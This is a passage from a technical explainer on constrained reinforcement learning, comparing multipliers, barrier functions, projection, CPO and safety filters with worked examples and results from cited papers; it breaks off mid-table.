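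Cancellation also affects the common practice of saving policies during training and deploying the one with the highest reward. In the alternating example, this rule selects the policy with a cost of 50. Any policy that earns more than the best allowed reward must break the limit, and the sensitivity bound gives the minimum excess. A reward of 5.5 is 2.25 above the best allowed reward, so at λ* = 0.09 the cost must exceed the limit by at least 2.25/0.09 = 25.

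A designer can discard every saved policy whose measured cost is above the limit before choosing one. This prevents the violation if the measurements are accurate, but the best policy left in the example never takes the risky action and earns only 1. No selection rule can do better here, because training did not produce a better policy that meets the limit.

### Zero duality gap

The zero duality gap of CMDPs seems to offer a way around the problem. For a multiplier λ, let D(λ) be the highest value that any policy achieves on J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d). This number is never below the best allowed reward, because the second term cannot lower the score of an allowed policy. The duality gap is the distance between the lowest D(λ) and the best allowed reward. For Problem B,

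D(λ) = 10 − 75λ for λ up to 0.09, and 1 + 25λ above that

The minimum is 3.25, at λ = 0.09. This equals the best allowed reward, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this holds for every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs and a strictly safe policy. The proof relies on mixing, which makes the best achievable reward a concave function of the limit. This concavity and the strictly safe policy together imply a zero gap. If the agent in Problem B could not mix, its best allowed reward would be 1, but the lowest D(λ) would still be 3.25, leaving a gap of 2.25.

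The result can fail when the agent must plan for the worst case among several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

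Even a zero duality gap gives the designer only the best reward and the right multiplier λ. At λ = 0.09, all policies in Problem B tie, and some policies tie whenever the solution has to randomize. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain such ties by showing that, for any fixed multiplier, at least one deterministic policy achieves the top score. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for treating a CMDP as an ordinary problem with a fixed multiplier.

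### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using an agent that moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to region 1 or region 2, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise be at the base as much as possible.

One solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability everywhere. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Now suppose a designer replaces the requirements with fixed rewards of 1 per step at the base, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2:

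- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity. It spends half its time there, so at least one region gets less than a third.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in region 1 forever. The same holds for region 2 with the roles reversed.
- If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward and all policies tie.

No choice of rewards singles out a policy that meets the requirements. At the correct multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the reward does not favor any action over another.

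As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multipliers after training. They train a policy that takes the current multipliers as input along with the agent's location, and learns the best behaviour for each combination. During deployment, the agent follows this policy for a few steps, measures how much time it spent in each region, and raises the multiplier of any region it has visited too little. Once that multiplier is high enough, the agent goes there and stays until the multiplier falls again.

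The multipliers record past shortfalls, and an agent with memory does not need to randomize in this problem. For example, it could repeat the schedule base, region 1, region 1, base, region 2, region 2, which also gives each place a third of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent following the running multipliers satisfies every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the multipliers' step size.

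In their simulation, the agent switched between never staying in region 1 and always staying there. No 10-step stretch matched the required share, but the average over 1,000 stretches was one third. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

An ordinary primal-dual method can also keep running during deployment, but its policy has to relearn its behaviour whenever the multipliers change. In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for region 1 passed 1 after about 382,000 stretches, but the policy responded only after about 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in between.

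If the multipliers stop updating, the agent may stay in one region forever, so the method needs reliable cost measurements throughout deployment. It also suits only requirements for which a later surplus makes up for an earlier shortfall, such as spending a given share of time in a region. It does not suit a requirement to avoid injuring people, because being more careful later does not make up for an injury.

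### Making the final policy converge

Other methods change the training problem so that the last policy is itself close to the solution. One common change is to add τ times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, and τ sets the size of the bonus. In Problem B, the best response to a multiplier λ is then to take the risky action with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp((100λ − 9)/τ))

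With the bonus, p falls smoothly as λ increases instead of jumping from 1 to 0 as λ passes 0.09, so exactly one multiplier gives p = 0.25. For τ = 1, that multiplier is about 0.101. Training with the earlier step size of 0.001 now settles there, even if the learner finds the best policy in every round. A smaller τ makes p fall more steeply, so training requires smaller steps, below about 0.001·τ in this problem.

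The entropy bonus does not change the solution to Problem B, because the limit already fixes p. With more actions, the bonus usually lowers the reward. Suppose the agent also has a useless action with no reward and no cost. At τ = 0.5, the agent would choose that action about 9% of the time and lose 0.09 of reward. At τ = 0.1, the loss would be negligible.

Another change makes the multiplier leak, so that it loses a small fraction of its value in every round:

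λ ← max(0, (1 − ηκ)·λ + η·(cost − d))

Here κ sets the rate of the leak, which damps the oscillations that small gradient steps produce. The multiplier now settles where the cost exceeds the limit by κλ, the same lasting violation as under a squared penalty of strength 1/κ. In Problem A, κ = 0.01 gives x ≈ 1.02, as a squared penalty of strength 100 did.

Müller and colleagues combine both changes, as do Ding and colleagues in one of their two methods. Ding and colleagues' other method uses optimistic updates, which add no bias because they leave the objective unchanged. In each round, it takes a trial step using the previous gradients and measures the gradients at the trial point. It then takes the real step from the original point using the new gradients. The updates to the policy and the multiplier therefore each account for the other's expected change.

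Ding and colleagues compared both methods with a plain primal-dual method and one that uses a PID-controlled multiplier. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward, while the regularized one met the constraint with slightly less reward. The plain method's final policy broke the constraint. The PID method was stable but reached a much lower reward. All four methods used the same step size, so tuning each one separately might have changed the ranking.

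### Rates and assumptions

Lu and colleagues also use entropy and a leaking multiplier. Their algorithm takes one policy step and one multiplier step each round, then freezes the multiplier at the end and trains a policy for it. This would fail in the monitoring problem, but here the entropy bonus makes the best policy for each multiplier unique.

Lu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a choice between two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives none, but the agent has to choose the second at least 70% of the time. The solution is to choose the first arm with probability 0.3. A plain primal-dual method oscillated around this solution, while the new method settled. They describe the new method's constraint violation as converging to zero. With their settings of 0.01 for both τ and κ, however, the equations above give a probability of about 0.31 for the first arm, a lasting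 violation of about 0.01.

The table compares how many policy-gradient evaluations different methods need to bring the final policy's reward and cost within ε of their targets, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors:

| Method | Evaluations | Increase for a tenfold smaller ε | Conditions or drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion times | Episodes of fixed length |
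| Ding and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million times | One constraint |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per round | 1/ε^3.5 | About 3,200 times | Nearly exact policy for the first multiplier |
| Lu and colleagues, many policy steps per round | 1/ε² | 100 times | Nearly exact policy in every round |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log(1/ε) | Small | One constraint; coverage; possibly huge constants |

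These are upper bounds, so a method with a worse rate may still be faster on a given problem. The exponent for the method of Lu and colleagues drops from 3.5 to 2.75 with two policy steps per round, and to about 2.4 with three.

"Coverage" means that every state has some chance of being the starting state. This is unrealistic for many tasks. For example, a car does not start a trip in the middle of a skid. The optimistic method also requires all optimal policies to match in how often they visit each state. Lu and colleagues say that Ding and colleagues' regularized method requires coverage too, but Ding and colleagues say it does not.

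Lu and colleagues prove their own rates without assuming coverage. On two small grid tasks, their method converged fastest of the six methods tested and did not oscillate. However, both tasks were equally likely to start in any state, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when coverage fails.

### What deep networks lack

The fast rates apply to policies that store a separate probability for each state and action. Lu and colleagues extend theirs to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from weighted sums of fixed features. This extension requires the features to predict the value of every action with an error of order ε⁴ or less, which is about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1, up to constants. Deep networks learn their features during training, and Lu and colleagues leave such policies to future work.

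The duality gap is also only approximately zero when a network represents the policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where ε is now the largest error in the action probabilities and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. When they made an agent in a grid world treat groups of neighbouring squares as one state, the gap grew with group size. With very large groups, the agent could not learn the task.

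Their result assumes that the network can approximate any policy, but they acknowledge that most networks in use cannot. A typical network for continuous actions outputs only the mean of a bell curve, and sometimes its width. It can't represent a policy that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, because most actions drawn from a single bell curve centred between the two would steer at the obstacle.

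If no theorem covers the final policy, a designer has to measure its cost directly. Testing several of the last policies separately also shows whether training has settled. If their costs still move back and forth across the limit, whether the final policy is safe depends on when training happened to stop.

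## Barrier functions

A violation penalty acts only after a solution has passed the limit. A barrier acts earlier, because the amount it takes off the score grows without bound as the remaining slack shrinks to zero. Its typical error is therefore an unneeded margin inside the limit, paid for with reward. The protection holds only if the search starts inside the limit and never steps over it. (Control barrier functions, despite the name, are a different notion, which the next section covers.)

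### The margin and its price

With a logarithmic barrier of strength μ, Problem A becomes:

maximize −(x − 2)² + μ·log(1 − x)

Let s = 1 − x be the slack. The objective rises with slope 2 + 2s and the barrier falls with slope μ/s, so the best point satisfies

2s² + 2s = μ

| μ | Best x | Objective lost | Price μ/s | Largest stable gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.866 | 2.73 | 0.21 |
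| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.098 | 2.10 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 2.01 | 0.005 |

The slope μ/s is the barrier's marginal penalty on the constrained quantity, and it approaches λ* = 2 as μ shrinks. The margin s is therefore about μ/λ* for small μ.

When the objective is concave and the cost is convex, a classical result is that the barrier lowers the objective by at most μ. At the barrier's solution x, the slope of the objective equals λ times the slope of the cost, where λ = μ/s and s = d − g(x). The solution therefore also maximizes f(x) − λ·(g(x) − d), and the maximum is f(x) + (μ/s)·s = f(x) + μ. No allowed solution has a higher objective than this maximum. With m constraints, the bound is mμ.

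Problem B reaches the bound. Its best slack is μ/0.09, so a barrier of strength μ = 1 lowers the expected cost from 25 to 13.9 and the reward from 3.25 to 2.25. At a strength of 2.25 or more, the agent never takes the risky action.

A designer who wants a margin for measurement errors can set it more directly by tightening the limit, because the barrier's margin depends on the unknown λ*.

### The path as μ shrinks

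The solutions for all values of μ form a curve called the central path, which leads from deep inside the allowed set to the constrained solution. Classical solvers follow this path by solving the problem for a large μ, then repeatedly reducing μ and solving again from the previous solution.

Starting with a tiny μ would avoid the stages but make the search harder, because the barrier is then almost flat until just before the limit, where it becomes very steep. Belouadah and colleagues note this trade-off between a closer approximation and steeper gradients. In Problem A, reducing μ from 1 to 0.01 cuts the largest stable gradient step by a factor of about 40.

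### Crossing the limit

Suppose we solve Problem A with μ = 0.1, starting at x = 0 and taking gradient steps of size 0.1, more than twice the stable size. The first three steps reach 0.39, 0.70 and 0.92, and the fourth lands at 1.008, just outside the limit. The logarithm has no real value there, but a program can still evaluate the gradient formula, −μ/(1 − x). Its sign has changed, so the barrier now adds 12.6 to the slope, and the next step takes x to 2.46. The search settles near 2.05, further out than the unconstrained solution. A search that starts outside the limit ends up in the same place.

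An inverse barrier, which subtracts μ/(1 − x) from the objective, fails differently because it rewards points just outside the limit. With μ = 0.1, the best allowed point is x ≈ 0.80, which scores −1.94. At x = 0.99 the barrier subtracts 10. At x = 1.01 the denominator is negative, so the barrier adds 10 and the score is about 9. This bonus grows without bound as x approaches the limit from outside, so an optimizer that compares candidates' scores will select a tiny violation over every allowed solution. The software can prevent this by rejecting any candidate whose slack is zero or negative before it computes the barrier.

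That check is unreliable when the slack is computed from an estimated cost. In Problem B with μ = 0.1, the best policy has an expected cost of 23.9. If the learner estimates this cost from 100 runs, more than 40% of its estimates will be 25 or higher, where the barrier is undefined. With μ = 1, the expected cost is about three standard deviations below the limit, so such estimates are rare. Noise therefore limits how far a designer can usefully reduce μ.

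Even a positive slack estimate can give a poor gradient. If the measured slack s is off by a small amount e, the constraint's weight in the gradient, μ/s, is off by about μe/s². Halving the slack therefore quadruples the error. Averaging over n runs reduces the error by a factor of √n, so the learner needs 16 times as many runs to compensate.

### Interior-point policy optimization

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) brought the logarithmic barrier to reinforcement learning by adding log(d − J_C)/t to PPO's clipped objective. Here t is the inverse of μ, so the bound on lost reward is m/t. As above, the proof infers a maximum from matching slopes, which requires concavity that neural-network policies generally lack.

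In one experiment, an agent collected apples while keeping the expected number of bombs it picked up below 1. IPO settled at about 0.25 bombs, while CPO, an algorithm that solves an approximate constrained problem at each update, settled near 1. Both earned almost as much reward as without the constraint, so IPO gave up little reward on this task by staying further below the limit. A larger t increased both the reward and the constrained quantity, so Liu and colleagues could find a suitable value by binary search.

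The random policy at the start of training picked up about 0.8 bombs, which was below the limit of 1 but far above the limit of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used in their main experiment. A logarithmic barrier needs an extra rule when training starts above the limit.

In later tests by developers of rival methods, IPO exceeded the limit more often than it stayed within it. *P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) compared nine algorithms on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. IPO exceeded the limit on seven of the tasks, with costs from 32 to 143. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found IPO 3% to 9% over the limit on three of four tasks. Exact optimization of the barrier could not produce these results, so the likely causes are starts outside the limit, oversized steps and noisy costs. The developers may also have tuned IPO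 less carefully than their own methods.

### Keeping every policy inside the limit

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, addressed these causes with an algorithm called LB-SGD. At each step, it

1. averages several measurements of the objective, the costs and their gradients,
2. computes a cautious lower estimate of the slack,
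3. limits the step so that at least half of the slack remains, and
4. moves along the estimated gradient of the barrier problem.

In Problem A with an exact cost, the third rule would have allowed a step of at most about 0.04 from x = 0.92, so the search could not have crossed the limit.

With high probability, every point the algorithm tries is allowed, if several assumptions hold. The designer must know a starting point strictly inside the limit and an upper bound on how sharply the objective can curve. Extreme measurement errors must be rare. Near the limit, there must always be a direction that moves away from all the nearby constraints at once. For convex problems where only noisy values are available, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ measurements to reach an error of ε, compared with 1/ε³ for a method that is given the constraints in advance.

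Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD on three Safety Gym robots. To get a safe starting policy, they first trained each robot to reach a large goal area, then made the goal smaller. With an augmented Lagrangian, costs rose rapidly after the switch because the multiplier had to adapt to the new task. With LB-SGD, the robots kept costs within the limit but explored less and ended with slightly less reward. The policies had about 588,000 parameters, and neural networks estimated the costs, so the assumptions behind the guarantee did not strictly hold.

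*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) proved that LB-SGD works for CMDPs without a simulator. With high probability, every policy during training has an expected cost within the limit, and the final policy is close to the best one. Individual runs can still exceed the limit, as in Problem B.

The proof also assumes that the policy can represent nearly optimal behaviour and remains random enough to keep exploring. Common policy classes violate the second assumption as they approach deterministic behaviour.

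The number of samples again grows as 1/ε⁶, which follows from the noise calculation above. Near the solution, the slack is proportional to μ, and the gradient error must also be about μ. Each step then needs about 1/μ⁴ runs, and training takes about 1/μ² steps. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a million times as many samples. For the same reduction, a primal-dual method that guarantees zero violation only on average needs 10,000 times as many.

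With a single constraint, the bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ for a discount factor of 0.99. This is only an upper bound, and LB-SGD worked in a small grid world, where it needed fewer samples than the regularized method of Ding and colleagues. IPO also kept every policy safe there, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned its step size by hand. On a real robot, that tuning could cause violations.

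### Barriers that continue past the limit

Other designs give up the infinite wall so that training can recover from a violation. Dey and colleagues call theirs a permeable barrier. If z is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is

χ·ln(1 + exp(βz))/β

This is a smoothed absolute-value penalty that extends slightly inside the limit. For a coefficient χ, its slope is χ/2 at the limit and approaches χ beyond it. The parameter β controls how sharply the slope changes, and the algorithm adjusts χ like a Lagrange multiplier.

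Dey and colleagues state that the optimal values of the penalized and constrained problems differ by at most m·ln(2)/β. But their formula for the penalized problem leaves out χ, and their proof bounds the difference in only one direction. In Problem A with χ = 1, the best x is about 1.5 for any large β, because the penalty's slope never reaches λ* = 2. The optimal value is about −0.75 for the penalized problem and −1 for the constrained problem, and increasing β does not eliminate this difference.

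If χ adapts, training on Problem A can settle at x = 1 with χ = 4, so the adaptive coefficient is essential. Dey and colleagues tested P2BPO on eight tasks. On seven, it had the highest reward among the methods that met the cost limit, and on the eighth its cost was 27, above the limit of 25. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf tested it on a different set of eight tasks in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) and left it out of their comparison plot because its final cost was too high to fit. They suggest that a missing penalty coefficient may explain the high cost.

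The proactive method of Yang and colleagues uses a logarithmic barrier of strength 1/τ until the slack falls to 1/τ². From there it continues as a straight line with slope τ. The penalty therefore has a finite value everywhere, but τ now has to exceed λ*. In Problem A, it gives:

| τ | Best x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

If τ is too small, the optimizer keeps violating the constraint, as it does with a weak absolute-value penalty. If τ is above λ*, the optimizer stays inside the constraint by a margin that first grows and then shrinks as τ increases.

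*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar barrier to train language models, with separate settings for its strength σ and for the slack s₀ at which the straight line begins. The line's slope is σ/s₀, so a designer who gradually reduces σ must also reduce s₀, or the slope will eventually fall below λ*.

Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for actions that strongly affect the cost when the policy is near the limit. The formula uses the absolute values of both the action's effect on cost and the distance to the limit, so the bonus can be as large just outside the limit as just inside it, although they say it does not reward unsafe deviations. The bonus also adds a term to their bound on the gap from the best reward, and increasing τ does not remove that term.

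On four walking and running robots, with six random seeds each, the method's average cost was 3% to 6% below the limit, as expected from a barrier. Its reward was higher than IPO's on two robots and lower on the other two, where IPO exceeded the limit.

### Do barriers prevent oscillation?

Yang and colleagues present early penalties as a remedy for the oscillations of Lagrangian methods. In theory, a fixed barrier removes the main cause of these oscillations, because the weight it puts on the constraint depends only on the current slack. This weight does not accumulate past violations, and it falls as soon as the policy moves away from the limit. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each step improves the same fixed score, so the policy cannot cycle.

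Larger steps can still make the search bounce, as the last column of the first table shows. A second risk arises if the software computes the price once per round and then fully optimizes the policy against it. In Problem B with μ = 0.1, a policy with a cost of 10 has a slack of 15, so the price is only 0.007. At that price, the best policy takes the risky action every time, which raises the cost to 100.

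An adaptive coefficient can reintroduce the oscillation seen with a multiplier. On a running humanoid, Dey and colleagues found that the cost of P2BPO oscillated like a sine wave at β = 1, fluctuated close to the limit at β = 100 and was steadiest at β = 10. Problem A may explain this pattern. Near x = 1, the penalty raises the friction in the spring equation from 2 to 2 + β, so a small β adds little damping. A very large β creates a near-corner at the limit, and finite steps jump back and forth across it.

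The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that a barrier is one of several ways to get steady costs. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval for the final cost, which measures variation between training runs rather than swings within one run:

| Robot | Plain multiplier | Augmented Lagrangian | Proactive barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| Walker | 61 | 8 | 18 |
| Ant | 110 | 4 | 8 |
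| HalfCheetah | 294 | 4 | 16 |

The augmented Lagrangian, from Dai and colleagues, varied least on three of the four robots. The barrier method earned more reward on all four.

### When caution blocks a better solution

In the cosine example with ε = 0.6, the constrained solution has a loss of 0.8. With a barrier of strength 0.1, the best point is x = 0, where the loss is 1. The barrier therefore raises the loss by 0.2, which is twice the classical bound. That bound does not apply here because the problem is not convex.

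Shrinking μ afterwards does not move the search from x = 0. The cosine is flat there, so a small step towards the limit raises the barrier by more than it lowers the loss, however weak the barrier is. If the search had started at x = 0.1 with μ = 0.01, it would have reached a loss of about 0.81. The large initial μ, which was meant to guide the search, kept it away from the better region near the limit.

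Milosevic and colleagues argue that the opposite mistake, reaching the limit too early, matters more. When a neural network represents the policy, the limit is a curved surface in parameter space, and the search may then get stuck at a poor point on it. Usmanova and colleagues describe a similar problem with a method that improves a solution along one random direction at a time. The method can stall close to the limit, where few directions are both safe and useful.

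C3PO, an algorithm by Milosevic and colleagues, uses a barrier that recedes. Each update can use up to 5% of the remaining slack without a penalty, but using more incurs a steep penalty. If each update used its full allowance, the slack would fall to 1% of its starting value in about 90 updates. In theory this leaves no permanent margin, but a running humanoid still had a cost of only 1.2 under a limit of 25 after 10 million training steps.

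Their own results only weakly support the idea that early caution improves the final reward. CPO, which usually ended close to the limit, earned more than C3PO on five of the eight tasks. C3PO earned more on the other three, but on two of those it exceeded the limit by more than CPO did. C3PO had both a higher reward (4.5 compared with 0.7) and a lower cost on only one task, in which a robot pushes a box, and the rewards on that task varied widely between runs.

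## Projection onto the allowed set

Penalties, multipliers and barriers all change the score that the optimizer maximizes. A projection leaves the score alone and replaces a forbidden choice with the nearest allowed one. Authors use the word for three different operations:

| What the method corrects | What it needs to know | What it guarantees if that knowledge is right |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | The allowed set itself | Every corrected point is allowed |
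| A policy update | How expected cost changes near the current policy | Each new policy's expected cost is below the limit or not far above it |
| An action | How the system moves, and from which states it can stay safe | Every executed action is safe, even during training |

### Projecting a solution

The classical projected gradient method takes a step uphill on the objective, then projects the result onto the allowed set, and repeats. Suppose the search in Problem A starts at x = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The first three steps reach 0.4, 0.72 and 0.976. The fourth reaches 1.181, and the projection returns it to 1. Every later step goes from 1 to 1.2, and the projection returns it to 1 again.

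The method never computes a multiplier, but we can recover it from the size of the correction. At the solution, the projection removes 0.2 from each step, and dividing this by the step size gives λ* = 2.

For a smooth concave objective and a convex allowed set, small enough steps lead to the constrained solution. The method even solves the cosine example, where fixed weights and plain multipliers failed. For ε = 0.6, the allowed set runs from 0 to about 0.644. From any start above 0, the steps move right until the projection stops them at that upper end. If an allowed set has several separate pieces, however, the search may end in one that doesn't contain the best solution.

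Projection also depends on a correct description of the allowed set. In Problem B, the allowed policies are those with p up to 0.25, because the risky action costs 100. A designer who believes it costs 80 would allow p up to 0.3125, where the true expected cost is 31.25. Projection would not reveal the mistake, whereas a multiplier that responds to measured costs would correct it.

For a neural network, nobody has an exact description of the allowed parameters. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) therefore projects each proposed parameter change onto a conservative local approximation of the allowed set. It estimates the effect of a change from sampled updates and adds a term proportional to the square of the change's size, in case the constrained quantity curves upward. The guarantee holds only if the designer's bound on the curvature is large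 enough.

### Projecting a policy update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. In each round, it runs the current policy to estimate the gradient g of the reward, the gradient b of the cost, and the current excess c over the limit. It then looks for the parameter change Δ that solves

maximize g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½Δ·HΔ ≤ δ

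The matrix H measures how strongly a parameter change alters the policy's action probabilities. The second condition keeps the new policy within a "trust region" around the old one, where the linear estimates are reasonably accurate.

The error in the linear estimate grows with the size of the step. Suppose the limit in Problem A were x² ≤ 1. At x = 0.9, the cost is 0.81 and its slope is 1.8, so the linear estimate permits a step of about 0.106. The new x is 1.006, and its true cost is 1.011. The excess comes from the estimate's error, which equals the square of the step, so a step half as long would have a quarter of the error. The next update removes nearly all of the excess.

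Achiam and colleagues prove that, before the linear approximation, the excess after an update is at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,400 times ε, which is far too loose to guarantee that the cost stays within a limit of 25.

In practice, CPO guards against violations by shortening a step until the estimated constraint holds. If no step in the trust region can meet the limit, it ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues also created a margin by adding to the cost the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

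CPO computes its multipliers from scratch at every update, so they do not build up from past violations. In the original experiments, the constrained quantity settled close to its limit under CPO, while a primal-dual method often corrected too much or too little.

Strictly speaking, CPO solves a small constrained problem and does not project. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes a step that improves the reward, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the approximate constraint. Both methods build the correction into the policy's parameters, so the deployed policy can run on its own, which is usually not true of a policy that uses a safety filter.

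### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter must keep a system in states from which it can stay safe indefinitely, not just states that are safe now. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is one metre from a wall, a crash is already unavoidable, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

Control barrier functions achieve this by limiting how fast a system may approach the boundary. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach with cars in mind. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter permits an action only if

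rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

and executes the permitted action nearest to the proposed one. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard result that a system that starts in the safe set then stays there.

Suppose the agent in Problem A controls the speed at which x moves. With h = 1 − x and α = 1, the highest permitted speed is 1 − x, which is 1 at x = 0, 0.1 at x = 0.9 and zero at the limit. Even at the highest permitted speed, the remaining distance shrinks like e^(−t), so x never reaches 1. Unlike a logarithmic barrier, this rule does not change the reward, and it lets the agent get arbitrarily close to the limit.

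A larger α means later and harder braking. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this adjustable behaviour with older filters that typically act only at the boundary of the safe set.

The rule works only if the action directly affects the rate of change of h, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out. If the agent controls acceleration, its action cannot instantly change the speed. Designers then apply the rule twice, first to limit the speed and then to limit the acceleration. The resulting limit can require more braking than the brakes can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies when such conflicts leave the filter with no permitted action.

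A common workaround is to replace the filter's hard limit with a penalty for violating it, so the strict guarantee no longer holds. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) does this for robots controlled by acceleration.

### What an agent learns behind a filter

Now let the agent in Problem A propose x directly. If it proposes u, the filter executes min(u, 1), and the reward is

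−(min(u, 1) − 2)²

The reward rises with the proposal u until u reaches 1, then stays at −1. Proposals of 1, 5 and 1,000 lead to the same action and the same reward, so the agent gets no signal to lower its proposal.

Random exploration can teach the agent to propose values well above the limit of 1. Suppose the agent adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each proposal. If the proposals average 1, half of them fall below 1 and the average reward is about −1.52. If they average 2, the filter cuts nearly all of them to 1 and the average reward rises to about −1.01.

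Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this many-to-one mapping "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare two ways to train with a filter, which lose information in different places.

In the first arrangement, the filter is part of the environment, and the agent learns about it only from the results. Many agents use a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward of an action. A perfect critic would give the same value to every proposal that the filter maps to the same action, so it would be flat beyond the boundary, and the agent would have no slope to follow back to it.

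Projection can prevent the agent from finding a better action inside the limit. If the limit in Problem A were 3, the best action would be 2, with a reward of 0. An agent that starts by proposing 5 would execute 3 and earn −1. Small changes to its proposal in either direction would not change the reward, because nearby proposals are also projected to 3.

In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and training computes gradients through it. The critic then only has to evaluate executed actions. This moves the problem to the filter's Jacobian, the table of slopes that describes how the executed action responds to the proposal. If an action has two parts and the filter caps the first at 1, the proposal (3, 0.2) becomes (1, 0.2). Small changes to the 3 don't affect the executed action, so the Jacobian has a column of zeros and is rank-deficient. If the filter caps both parts,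 the whole Jacobian can be zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs. For a group of algorithms with random policies, including A2C, even the training updates are identical. The designs differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state. For these algorithms, a filter in the policy should harm training more, because the zeros in the Jacobian are exact, while a real critic is never perfectly flat and its errors may leave some slope to follow.

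### Penalizing corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract w·(proposed action − executed action)² from the reward. In Problem A without exploration noise, any positive w makes u = 1 the best proposal. An ordinary squared penalty left the solution somewhat over the limit at every finite strength, because the objective was still rising there. The filter makes the reward flat beyond the limit, so even a weak penalty is enough.

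If the filter is part of the policy, the designer can instead add the current correction to the training loss, which can move a proposal only as far as the boundary of the allowed set, or train a second critic to predict future corrections, which can move it into the interior.

Markgraf and colleagues tested these remedies on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a robot past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried four penalty weights. The table shows average returns for TD3, using the best weight for each remedy:

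| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

The filter in the environment did better on three of the four tasks without a remedy, as the theory suggests. Adding a remedy let the filter in the policy match or beat it, but training took about 3 to 12 times as long. The comparison slightly favours the filter in the policy, because the last column shows the best of eight settings and the penalty column shows the best of four.

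Action aliasing can also ruin task performance even when the filter maintains safety. With A2C on the pendulum and no penalty, the filter intervened 170 times on average and the return was −177. A penalty weight of 0.5 reduced the average to less than one intervention and raised the return to −25. At a weight of 2, the return fell back to −156.

An agent can need fewer corrections and still perform worse. On the energy task, TD3 with a penalty weight of 1 needed no corrections, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. On the navigation task, penalties made A2C trigger more corrections, with the average rising from 57 without a penalty to 100 at a weight of 1, while the return fell from −19 to −50. This may be partly because the penalty measures the size of corrections rather than their number. Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance when the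 best route passes close to obstacles.

### Removing the filter

An agent that learns behind a filter can come to depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight whose outer edges lay outside the permitted area. They penalized corrections with four different weights, then tested each policy with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250:

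| Weight on corrections | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
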